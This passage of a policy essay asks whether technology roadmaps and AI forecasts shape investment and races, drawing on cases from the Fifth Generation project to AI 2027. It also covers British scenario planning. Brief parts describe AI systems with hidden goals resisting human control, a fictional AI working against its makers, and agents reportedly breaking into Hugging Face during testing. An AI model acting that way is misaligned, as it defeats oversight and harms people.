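For example, Washida and Yahata report that one stated aim of the 2006 technology strategy map from Japan's economy ministry, METI, was to explain the ministry's research investments to the public and seek their understanding. They believe that this biased the map towards forecasts that its technologies would spread. METI was open about this use, presenting the map as a tool for outside communication and networking. Akai, from a national institute that worked with METI on the map, listed accountability to taxpayers among the purposes of its roadmaps, along with project management and shared understanding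 between experts and government.

A document can legitimately explain public spending, but officials misuse it when they later cite it as independent evidence that the spending was wise.

Washida and Yahata tried to measure how inaccurate such documents were, but their test was unfair. In May 2019 they asked 262 members of the public whether various scenarios had come true. On average, 25 per cent agreed for three scenarios based on METI's map, against 40 to 43 per cent for scenarios made by horizon scanning, a method that starts from early signs of social change. But the map's scenarios described Japan around 2025, so they still had about six years to come true. Washida had also helped to produce some of the horizon-scanning scenarios.

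Collingridge expected this kind of bias from experts generally. He thought their work tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commissioned it. He also described a self-fulfilling forecast he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners assume generous growth in demand because they fear a shortage. They build power stations to match, and consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. An evaluator would score the forecast as accurate, although demand might have been lower if the planners had built fewer stations.

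It is harder to show that a report changed nothing. According to Physics World's *Living with foresight*, companies and public bodies had committed more than £350 million to initiatives reflecting British foresight priorities by the start of 1997, but little of this was new money. Funders may have attached the new label to projects they already supported, or moved existing money to better uses. The spending total is consistent with either. A better test is whether the report led its sponsor to drop something it had planned to fund.

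### What defenders of foresight reply

Many defenders of foresight say the process is more valuable than the predictions. Advocates of responsible innovation, a movement to bring social concerns into research early, want researchers to explore possibilities without claiming to predict. Officials, companies and scientists who work on a roadmap together may also discover shared needs, even if its dates turn out to be wrong.

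This is a good defence of workshops, including those behind the chip roadmap. It is less convincing for a large Delphi survey, whose experts may never meet. It also does not explain why the organisers publish a precise year for each topic. If the discussion is what matters, they could say so and warn officials not to plan around the dates.

Defenders also reply that nobody can plan without forecasting. A government that trains doctors for thirty-year careers is assuming something about what machines will do in medicine, whether or not it writes the assumption down. Even Collingridge's preference for flexible technology depends on a rough forecast. Suppose a tax office can buy a rigid AI system for 100 that costs another 60 if it proves to be a mistake, or a flexible one for 120 that costs 10 to correct. The flexible system is cheaper on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 40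 per cent, the point at which both cost 124 (100 + 60 × 0.4 and 120 + 10 × 0.4).

Sceptics can accept this and still object that the tax office has a much easier task than dating a technology thirty years ahead. It only has to judge whether the chance of something going wrong is above or below 40 per cent, not what will go wrong or in which year.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents flexible regulation and early prediction of several possible futures as separate ways out of the dilemma. A government could do both, and stating its assumptions would at least let other people check them. After his review, Muehlhauser intended to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities so that Open Philanthropy could eventually learn from its own record.

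He also describes naming judges in advance to settle questions that are hard to word precisely. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether either of two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new nuclear energy technology by the end of 2018. Two named people would settle the answer, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed. This takes effort, and Muehlhauser admits that many of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts are still too imprecise to score.

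## The case that optimistic roadmaps speed up and normalise AI development

Critics worry more about the influence of optimistic roadmaps than about their accuracy, because a forecast can change how much people spend on a technology even if it is wrong. They argue that a roadmap predicting advanced AI by a certain date attracts money and researchers, alarms rival countries and makes the technology seem inevitable, whether or not anyone knows how to make it safe.

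Sarma and colleagues partly accept this argument. They write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent to AI and may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They also think the effect can be useful, because shared forecast dates could help safety researchers and regulators prepare together. But their historical example is Moore's law, and they do not estimate how large the effect is for AI.

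### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about future technology affect what people do now. One of its central ideas, which the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente developed in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, is that a promised technology can turn from an option into a requirement. Researchers seeking support promise that a technology could do something useful. If funders accept the promise, they put it on their agenda and other people start to plan around it. The researchers then have to deliver, and competitors who doubted the promise have to explain why they are not working on the technology too.

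Suppose a report forecasts that the hypothetical cooking robot will arrive by 2036. A ministry cites the report in its strategy for care homes and sets aside money for trials. A kitchen manufacturer reads the strategy and hires robotics engineers because it expects its rivals to do the same. A university opens a course to train more engineers. By 2030, there is no new evidence about whether the robot will work, but an official who wants to cancel the trials has to face a manufacturer, a university and students who would all lose out.

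*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this research to essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It explains that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a similar loop in AI finance. Investors pay for data centres because they expect future revenue or strategic advantage, and the data centres then affect what developers can build.

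The loop can also reverse. If the returns come late, investors are left with debts and valuations that depended on them, and they may stop investing. An optimistic roadmap could therefore speed up a technology for a few years and then slow it down. Critics of such roadmaps rarely count this later slowdown in the roadmaps' favour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios about AI for usually leaving out self-fulfilling beliefs. It refers to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. Beliefs about technology are less self-fulfilling, because belief alone cannot make a robot's hand tolerate boiling water. It can attract funding for more attempts, but that helps only if one of them can succeed.

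### How one country's plan provokes another

Governments also read each other's plans. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that a race to develop AI, or even just talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They do not claim the talk is baseless. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

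Talk alone could start a race, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government can test an AI system for a year before using it. If a rival gets ahead during that year, the government loses 100. If it skips the tests, it keeps its lead but loses 20 on average from accidents. Testing is better if the rival's chance of getting ahead is below 20 per cent.

At first the government puts that chance at 10 per cent, so testing has an expected loss of 10 and skipping the tests has one of 20. Then it reads a report about the rival's ambitions and raises its estimate to 40 per cent. Testing now has an expected loss of 40, so the government skips the tests. The rival notices the hurry, does the same calculation and hurries too. Both countries are now racing, even if the report was wrong when it came out.

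In the release dilemma between two AI developers described earlier, each firm did better by rushing, regardless of what it believed about the other. Here the decision depends on what is believed about the rival, so better information could prevent the race. This is the strongest reason to write carefully about other countries' plans.

Some people also stand to benefit from making a rival's progress look fast. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The article draws largely on a paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on the warning he and Cave gave in 2018.

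### How dates and omissions affect what seems normal

Publishing a predicted date can shift discussion from whether a technology should be built to when it will arrive. If a panel predicts that machines will do all scientific research by 2040, people will naturally discuss whether that date is too early or too late. A Delphi questionnaire gives respondents nowhere to say that nobody should build such machines. Some questionnaires let them answer "never", but that is still a prediction about whether the machines will be built.

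The effect is probably stronger when the people who set the date are also building the technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future projected by those closest to a technology's development, who claim the authority to define which futures are possible and desirable. Outsiders find it hard to dispute this claim because the insiders know more about the technology, though that knowledge doesn't make them better judges of what everyone else should want.

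Critics also say that a report can normalise neglect of safety by leaving it out. An early example is *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It proposed to develop machine intelligence through three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Its eight considerations for choosing such projects included military usefulness, the likely benefit to research and the chance of passing the results to the armed forces, but none concerned the harm a machine's mistakes could cause.

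DARPA mentioned commanders' worries about how autonomous systems would behave as a country moved from peace to war, but it treated unpredictable situations mainly as a reason to build more capable computers. The objection came from outsiders, including Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which feared that the programme would produce autonomous weapons.

It is harder to show that leaving safety out of a document changes what its readers consider normal. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving one group of officials a roadmap with a safety chapter and another group the same roadmap without it, then asking each group to divide a budget. Without such evidence, the claim is plausible but unproven, and a missing chapter may only reflect priorities that readers already had.

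### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's "fifth generation" computer project is a good historical test of the race mechanism. Japan presented the plan in October 1981 at a Tokyo conference that included foreign government delegations. Earlier generations of computers had used valves, transistors and increasingly dense chips to process data. The new machines were meant to reason with knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages. The ten-year project began in 1982 under Japan's trade ministry. One target was a computer that could draw 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when existing machines of this type managed about 10,000.

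The plan alarmed people abroad. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind unless it made a similar effort. Feigenbaum was a leading researcher in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, so his field stood to gain from the alarm.

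The forecasts about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project were wrong. The New York Times reported in 1992 that the project was ending without having met many of its goals, after the government had spent more than $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel computers, which use many processors at once, but Japanese manufacturers did not want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone who would take it. The newspaper credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

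The US Strategic Computing programme grew out of a proposal by Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He suggested the idea to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981, just as Japan was announcing its project. In a written version from September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by pointing to competition with Japan, which he believed would spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology.

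Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), shows that the people in charge had mixed motives. Kahn thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had starved American computer research and that chips, computer design and AI were ready to advance. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at MIT, was alarmed by Japan and began calling company presidents. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was not a major threat, partly because of the technical path it had taken. He still found it useful, and the historians call it "a potent political lever" for getting new money.

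By May 1983 Kahn's draft had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat. The published plan appeared that October and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It opened with military problems. In one example, four approaching aircraft suddenly flew off in different directions, and a radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home took several days to correct the fault.

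DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years, on top of its existing computer research. Roland and Shiman attribute the programme to a combination of four things: researchers' belief that the technology was ready, President Reagan's increase in defence spending, Japan's announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of them. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its funding before they finished, so they had little reason to flatter the agency, though they never gained complete access to its records.

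Their evidence suggests that Japan's plan helped to sell an American programme that its founder already wanted. The plan may have made the programme larger or sped up its approval, but nobody can say by how much. Cooper used the foreign threat to raise money even though he doubted that it was serious, which suggests that better information will not always prevent a race.

The connection is more direct in Britain. In July 1982 an industry minister, John Butcher, told Parliament that the country supported fifth-generation technologies only "in a rather fragmentary way". He had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise on further support (Hansard, 1982). *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) describes the committee as a response to the Japanese programme. The committee reported within months, and a five-year research programme named after Alvey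 began in 1983. *Computers of tomorrow* (Elektor, 1986) put the programme's budget at £350 million, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry.

*Project START*, an article in a computing journal, names the European Community's ESPRIT programme and MCC, an American research consortium, as further responses to Japan. MCC opened in 1983 with nineteen member companies, which invested $300 million over the next eight years. Dertouzos's calls had helped bring its founders together.

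Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the larger effect was on how European governments organised research. Their delegations returned from the Tokyo conference convinced that Japan had a better system, and the governments began to pay companies and universities to work together. Treleaven, who worked at University College London, recalls that reading an early draft of the Japanese plan felt like having a "Road Map". His assessment is favourable to the project, but his account of the European programmes agrees with what Alvey and Butcher said at the time.

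A plan that missed its own goals therefore led other countries to spend a great deal of money, but it is much less certain that it sped up AI. Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled both the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, which had raised many people's hopes, were among the biggest disappointments. But speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets, and the programme helped to make parallel computers practical. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but they credit many programmes and companies for this.

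The episode also cannot be used to test the claim that a race makes developers careless, because the AI systems of the 1980s were too limited to do much damage. A rushed programme mostly wasted money.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He observed that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were providing a roughly equal gain. Together they multiply effective computing power by about ten every year, or 10,000 over four years. Aschenbrenner expected a jump in ability as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

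In the essays, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China, guard its AI laboratories much more closely and take the safety of superhuman systems seriously. He expected the government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and compared the situation to the Manhattan Project.

Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Critics of race rhetoric can reasonably point to the resemblance, but neither that nor the timing proves that the commission took the idea from Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project was an obvious comparison for anyone who thought of AGI as a decisive weapon, and companies were promoting a race with China through other channels.

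The link between forecasts and investment is easier to see. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after his essays, and the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. However, the fund bought shares that others could have bought, and the sum was small compared with what the largest technology companies were spending on data centres.

### *AI 2027*

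*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027. The company uses them to speed up its own research, and by the end of the year they are far more intelligent than people. Meanwhile, China steals one of the company's models, and the American and Chinese governments both become afraid to stop AI development.

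In October 2027 the public learns that the company's latest system may be working against its makers. In one of the story's two endings, the company and the government carry on because China is close behind, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down, return to a system they can understand better, and keep control, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The writers did not recommend either ending.

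Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario and that some of it worried him. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on if America stopped.

Vance's answer is close to the reasoning that leads to disaster in the scenario. Critics can take it as evidence that even a vivid warning leads politicians to think in terms of a race. But Vance had been talking about competition with China before the scenario came out, and he may have been applying a view he already held. The interview shows that a senior official read the document, but not that he made any decision differently afterwards.

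Researchers who advise governments read both works. Sarma and colleagues cite them and thank Kokotajlo for his comments on their report. However, they recommend preparing for a range of possible AI futures, which is quite different from calling for a race.

### OpenAI's dates for automating research

A company's targets differ from an outsider's forecast because the company can spend money to meet them. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of September 2026 for a research "intern" and March 2028 for an automated researcher. He said the company might completely fail to meet them, but he thought the public had an interest in knowing its plans.

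On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so its announcement is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be.

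Even so, the announcement probably makes the next date, March 2028, more persuasive. Readers who dismissed it as publicity in 2025 now have some reason to take it seriously, and rival companies have a reason to set earlier dates. Discussion also tends to shift from whether a company should automate AI research at all to whether OpenAI is on schedule.

Defenders of publishing such goals can argue that OpenAI would almost certainly pursue them anyway. Faster research is valuable to any AI company, and its engineers could work towards a secret target just as well as a public one, so publication would add little speed. It also gives regulators about eighteen months' notice of the company's plans. Critics would answer that notice is useful only if somebody acts on it. They could add that a public target is harder to abandon, because missing it would embarrass the company in front of its investors.

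### The whole brain emulation roadmap

A roadmap might also speed up a technology that its writers did not set out to promote. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The roadmap divided the task into three technical problems: scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model and simulating the model.

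Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much detail a copy of a brain would need, so they estimated the computing power for several levels. If a model of neurons sending signals to each other was enough, a million-dollar supercomputer might be able to run it by about 2019. If the model also had to include the chemistry inside the cells, the date moved to about 2044. These dates covered only the computing power, and a copy would also need adequate scans and models.

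Some people interested in AI safety hoped that brain emulation would arrive before other forms of advanced AI, because a copied human mind might keep human values. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that work on emulation could bring forward a riskier kind of AI, a problem he called technology coupling. To copy a whole brain, researchers would have to learn a great deal about how its parts process information. Engineers could use that partial knowledge to build brain-like AI long before anyone finished a complete copy. Such a system would have some of the brain's abilities without its human motives, and might be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or AI designed on other principles.

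Anyone writing a roadmap should ask what a reader could build after completing only half of the steps. This applies to roadmaps for AI safety too, because methods for understanding or controlling a model can also make it more useful and so more profitable.

The feared shortcut has not been the main route to advanced AI so far. Developers built today's leading systems mostly by training large artificial neural networks on text, images and other data, and did not need detailed brain scans. There is no good evidence that the 2008 roadmap changed the pace of research in either field. In his argument, Bostrom explains how a roadmap could backfire, but not how often that happens.

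### Computing power, money and the calls to slow down

Defenders of roadmaps reply that critics overestimate their influence. Even without a government report, companies would have noticed the steady growth in computing power and the better models that came with it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably did more to convince investors than any roadmap, because investors could try it themselves.

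Critics can answer that money and documents are not separate causes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* argues that expectations about future productivity organise today's investment, so whoever shapes the expectations also affects the spending. This is true, but investors form expectations from many things, including sales figures, product demonstrations and what their competitors are buying. The argument therefore doesn't show that roadmaps produced those expectations.

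The evidence doesn't establish what would have happened if nobody had published these documents. For the Fifth Generation, historians at least have proposals, budgets and interviews from inside the programmes that responded. Nothing comparable is public for *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* or OpenAI's targets, and no one has shown whether AI would have advanced more slowly, or companies would have taken more care, without them.

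Researchers could narrow the gap in evidence by comparing investment in the weeks before and after a prominent forecast with investment around the release of a major model. They could also interview officials to find decisions that changed after a briefing. Even then, forecasts tend to appear when a field is already moving quickly, so some of the apparent effect would be due to the technical news that prompted the forecast.

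The second reply is that many of these documents are warnings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a story in which racing ends in catastrophe, hoping to start a wide discussion of how to avoid it. If they had kept quiet, the AI companies would still have had their own private forecasts, and the public would have had less reason to worry. The label "optimistic roadmap" is partly wrong for such a work, because it is optimistic about how quickly AI will improve but very pessimistic about the result.

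A reader can still accept the forecast and ignore the warning. An investor who believes the dates in *AI 2027* may buy shares in chip companies, and a general may ask for a larger budget. Writers cannot prevent this, but they can make it less likely by explaining what would slow development down and by not overstating the threat from a rival country.

In 2026 alarm about fast progress also contributed to demands for restraint, including an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve themselves. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. The news agency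 ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

This is evidence against the idea that forecasts of rapid progress can only encourage a race. Self-improving AI was the central danger in *AI 2027*, and two leading companies were now citing a similar danger to argue for caution. But forecasts were not the only influence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. The attack may have persuaded people who had not been convinced by a scenario.

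The commitments are also easier to make than the slowdown itself, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind but could lose its lead by slowing down alone. A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Later that month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

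## The case for using foresight to prepare for several futures

Supporters of this approach think governments worry too much about when advanced AI will arrive and too little about what they would do if it came early, late or in an unexpected form. A ministry with a workable plan for each case would be prepared even if it got the date wrong.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason to prepare for several futures. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that about 46 per cent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035. Another 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. Few chose anything in between. Averaging the answers would produce a forecast of a moderately concentrated industry,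 which hardly any of the experts expect. A government that planned for that average could be badly prepared for both of the futures they do expect.

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, adds that a prediction presents the future as fixed and leaves people little room to shape it. Presenting several scenarios partly addresses the criticism of optimistic roadmaps, because readers are less likely to mistake them for a timetable, especially if AI falls short of expectations in one of them.

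### RAND's comparison with defence planning

Sarma and colleagues think governments should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures, using defence planning as a model. Military planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, but they prepare without waiting for agreement. They look for events that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, particularly those for which nobody has a good plan. Sarma and colleagues want American agencies to prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

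The comparison with defence planning is useful but imperfect, because defence planners know roughly what an invasion looks like and which forces they could send. AGI has no precedent, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, so an agency would have to guess both what the systems could do and how to respond.

Supporters of preparing for several futures also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how likely an event would be if a government took a particular decision. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening cannot tell whether a decision would change that chance, which is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers by 2030 at 20 per cent, and the attack would cost £4 billion. Replacing old software would cost £300 million. If this cut the chance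 to 8 per cent, it would save £480 million on average (0.12 × £4 billion) and be worth doing. If it cut the chance only to 15 per cent, it would save £200 million on average, which is less than the software would cost.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If a government replaces its software, for example, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had kept the old system. Forecasters can still build a track record by answering many such questions, but only for the options that governments choose.

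Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives. Technical staff, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make most sense if AGI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes most sense if it arrives late. They also give the case against preparing too much. Money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems, and premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply.

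Sarma and colleagues admit two weaknesses in this advice. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, many of the recommended preparations would come too late. The report also largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue and does not work out what would happen if they stalled, which is a significant omission in an argument for considering many futures.

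Language models drafted most of the report. The lead researcher gave outlines and direction to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, and the research team checked and revised the drafts. The team found outdated facts, overconfident claims and references to nonexistent papers, and every co-author then checked every reference. The team saw no sign that the errors favoured a particular conclusion. Still, the report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and three such organisations made the models used to draft it.

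### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a more practical attempt to prepare for several futures, including two in which progress slows. It replaces scenarios that the office drew up in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts.

For the earlier set, the office chose five important uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the internally inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

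The 2026 update separates the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use, so there are now six uncertainties. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six:

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
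| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score is not always good. A 5 for security means AI systems mostly behave as intended, but a 5 for labour displacement means they mainly replace workers. Even a 1 for capability means systems are substantially better than those of 2026.

In the Slow Burn scenario, technical limits slow progress after 2028, and public opposition and legal worries restrict how people use AI. The economy gains little. Progress also slows in the Open Frontier scenario, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best private ones. Businesses, criminals and hostile states all get cheap AI.

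AI can do most of the work of a remote employee in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In the first, people still supervise most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies supply the leading systems, firms use them to replace office staff, and British unemployment reaches recession levels while much of the profit goes abroad.

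In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and outperform experts at almost every intellectual task. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and resists human control. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race with China.

The two middle scenarios are the best argument for the method. They have the same capability score, so even a minister with a perfect forecast of what AI could do in 2030 would not know whether to expect stable employment or mass redundancies. That depends more on who owns the systems, how quickly firms adopt them and where the law requires a person to stay involved.

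The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can add their own policies and see what happens. It suggests three exercises:

- In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, much as the makers of a roadmap do.
- In stress testing, they ask what would help or hinder a proposed policy in each of the five scenarios, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now.
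- In the third exercise, they introduce an unexpected shock and see whether it would disrupt the policy or push the country towards a different scenario.

### One policy in four futures

Suppose a department plans to retrain displaced office workers to install and check AI systems. It will fund 40,000 places a year at £5,000 each, a total of £200 million. The scheme and its numbers are invented, but the conditions come from the British scenarios.

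In the Slow Burn scenario, AI replaces mainly junior staff and creates few jobs installing or auditing it. Only 10,000 people apply, and the department wastes £150 million on empty places.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, 40,000 people apply and find work overseeing AI systems. The department assumed a similar future when it wrote the plan, perhaps without noticing.

In Transformation Economy, 200,000 people apply, five for every place. Many of those who get in learn the wrong skills, because people overrule AI systems less and less often. The new jobs mostly need manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The government also collects less income tax just as more people need help.

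In Take-Off, about as many people lose their jobs. A further problem is that the course teaches people to check AI systems, but nobody can now follow the leading system's reasoning well enough to check it.

After this test, the department might fund only 10,000 permanent places. It could also pay colleges £20 million a year to be ready to add up to 90,000 more, many of them in care and construction.

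| | Applicants | Original plan: trained | Original plan: cost | Revised plan: trained | Revised plan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 10,000 | 10,000 | £200m | 10,000 | £70m |
| Augmented Growth | 40,000 | 40,000 | £200m | 40,000 | £220m |
| Transformation Economy | 200,000 | 40,000 | £200m | 100,000 | £520m |

The revised plan costs £20 million more in the future that suited the original plan and saves £130 million in Slow Burn. It also works better in Transformation Economy, but 100,000 applicants still miss out. Retraining could not solve the problem in that scenario anyway, since only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The department would also need a plan for income support, preferably one that did not rely on taxing wages.

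### How a trigger would work

The revised scheme needs a trigger for opening the extra places. The department has to choose something to measure, set a threshold, and make sure somebody collects the figures and has the authority to spend the money.

The trigger also has to allow for delay. Suppose applications double every six months in the faster scenarios, and colleges need a year to open new places. To have 40,000 places ready when 40,000 people want them, the department must act two doublings earlier, at 10,000 applications. But applications also reach 10,000 in the Slow Burn scenario and then stop rising, so a trigger early enough for the faster scenarios would cause a false alarm in that one.

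The department could reduce false alarms by also requiring that applications have risen quickly for several months. Or it could help colleges prepare faster. If colleges needed only six months, the department could wait until there were 20,000 applications. Faster preparation may be the better investment, because it helps even if the trigger is badly chosen.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for AI policy: AI systems showing that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event should lead governments to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

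They also recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before its release, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand because that takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

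Later in the report, however, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to set in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances. They would use the indicators to guide regular assessment, without committing anyone to a particular action.

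This caution is reasonable for capabilities that nobody understands yet, but it gives up much of the benefit of a trigger, which is that officials decide what to do before they are under pressure. The history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Perhaps policy did not change after those milestones because nobody had agreed beforehand what should follow. A government could commit to a procedure instead of a fixed response. For example, it could require a minister to publish a decision within 60 days of the event, with a modest safety measure taking effect if the minister misses the deadline.

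### What European experts wanted and what they expected

A trigger is of little use without an authority that can respond to it. The European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* thought having such an authority mattered more than the details of AI law.

The survey was a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements about policy. The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and charities. Only two people from industry replied in the first round and one in the second.

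The researchers first asked the panel how likely and how desirable various developments were, then focused on specific policies in the second round. They did not show the panel the full results of the first round, and they let new people join the second. The new participants brought in more opinions, but readers cannot tell from the survey whether experts changed their minds after seeing what others thought.

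About 81 per cent of the panel thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Some 86 per cent wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought them likely. There was a similar gap for citizens' panels and other forms of public participation. When officials use backcasting, which means planning backwards from a desirable future, their plans can easily depend on steps that few experts expect anyone to take.

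The experts disagreed about the EU's AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. About a third thought its approach would probably hold up as general-purpose systems improved, a quarter thought it probably would not, and the rest were neutral. One expert called the law too complex and ambiguous, while others thought broad definitions would help it adapt. The panel also split over whether other countries would copy EU rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of frontier AI. Fifty-eight per cent favoured regulating chips and computing power, and 21 per cent opposed it.

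They agreed more about what would keep the law useful as technology changed. Some 84 per cent thought it important to give regulators enough resources to enforce the law. Only half thought the same about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. Four-fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself, although a panel with more people from industry might have answered differently.

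The survey is too small to show what European experts in general believe. But the preference for well-resourced regulators fits RAND's advice to build abilities useful in many futures, and it comes from a different group using a different method.

### Why a government might still do nothing

One objection to scenarios is that they commit nobody to anything. The Government Office for Science says at the start of its report that the report is not a statement of policy. The foreword says that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name a policy that changed because of them. Such changes may well have happened without the public seeing them, since departments rarely publish early drafts. To show that a policy changed, a department would need to publish the versions from before and after the exercise and explain the difference.

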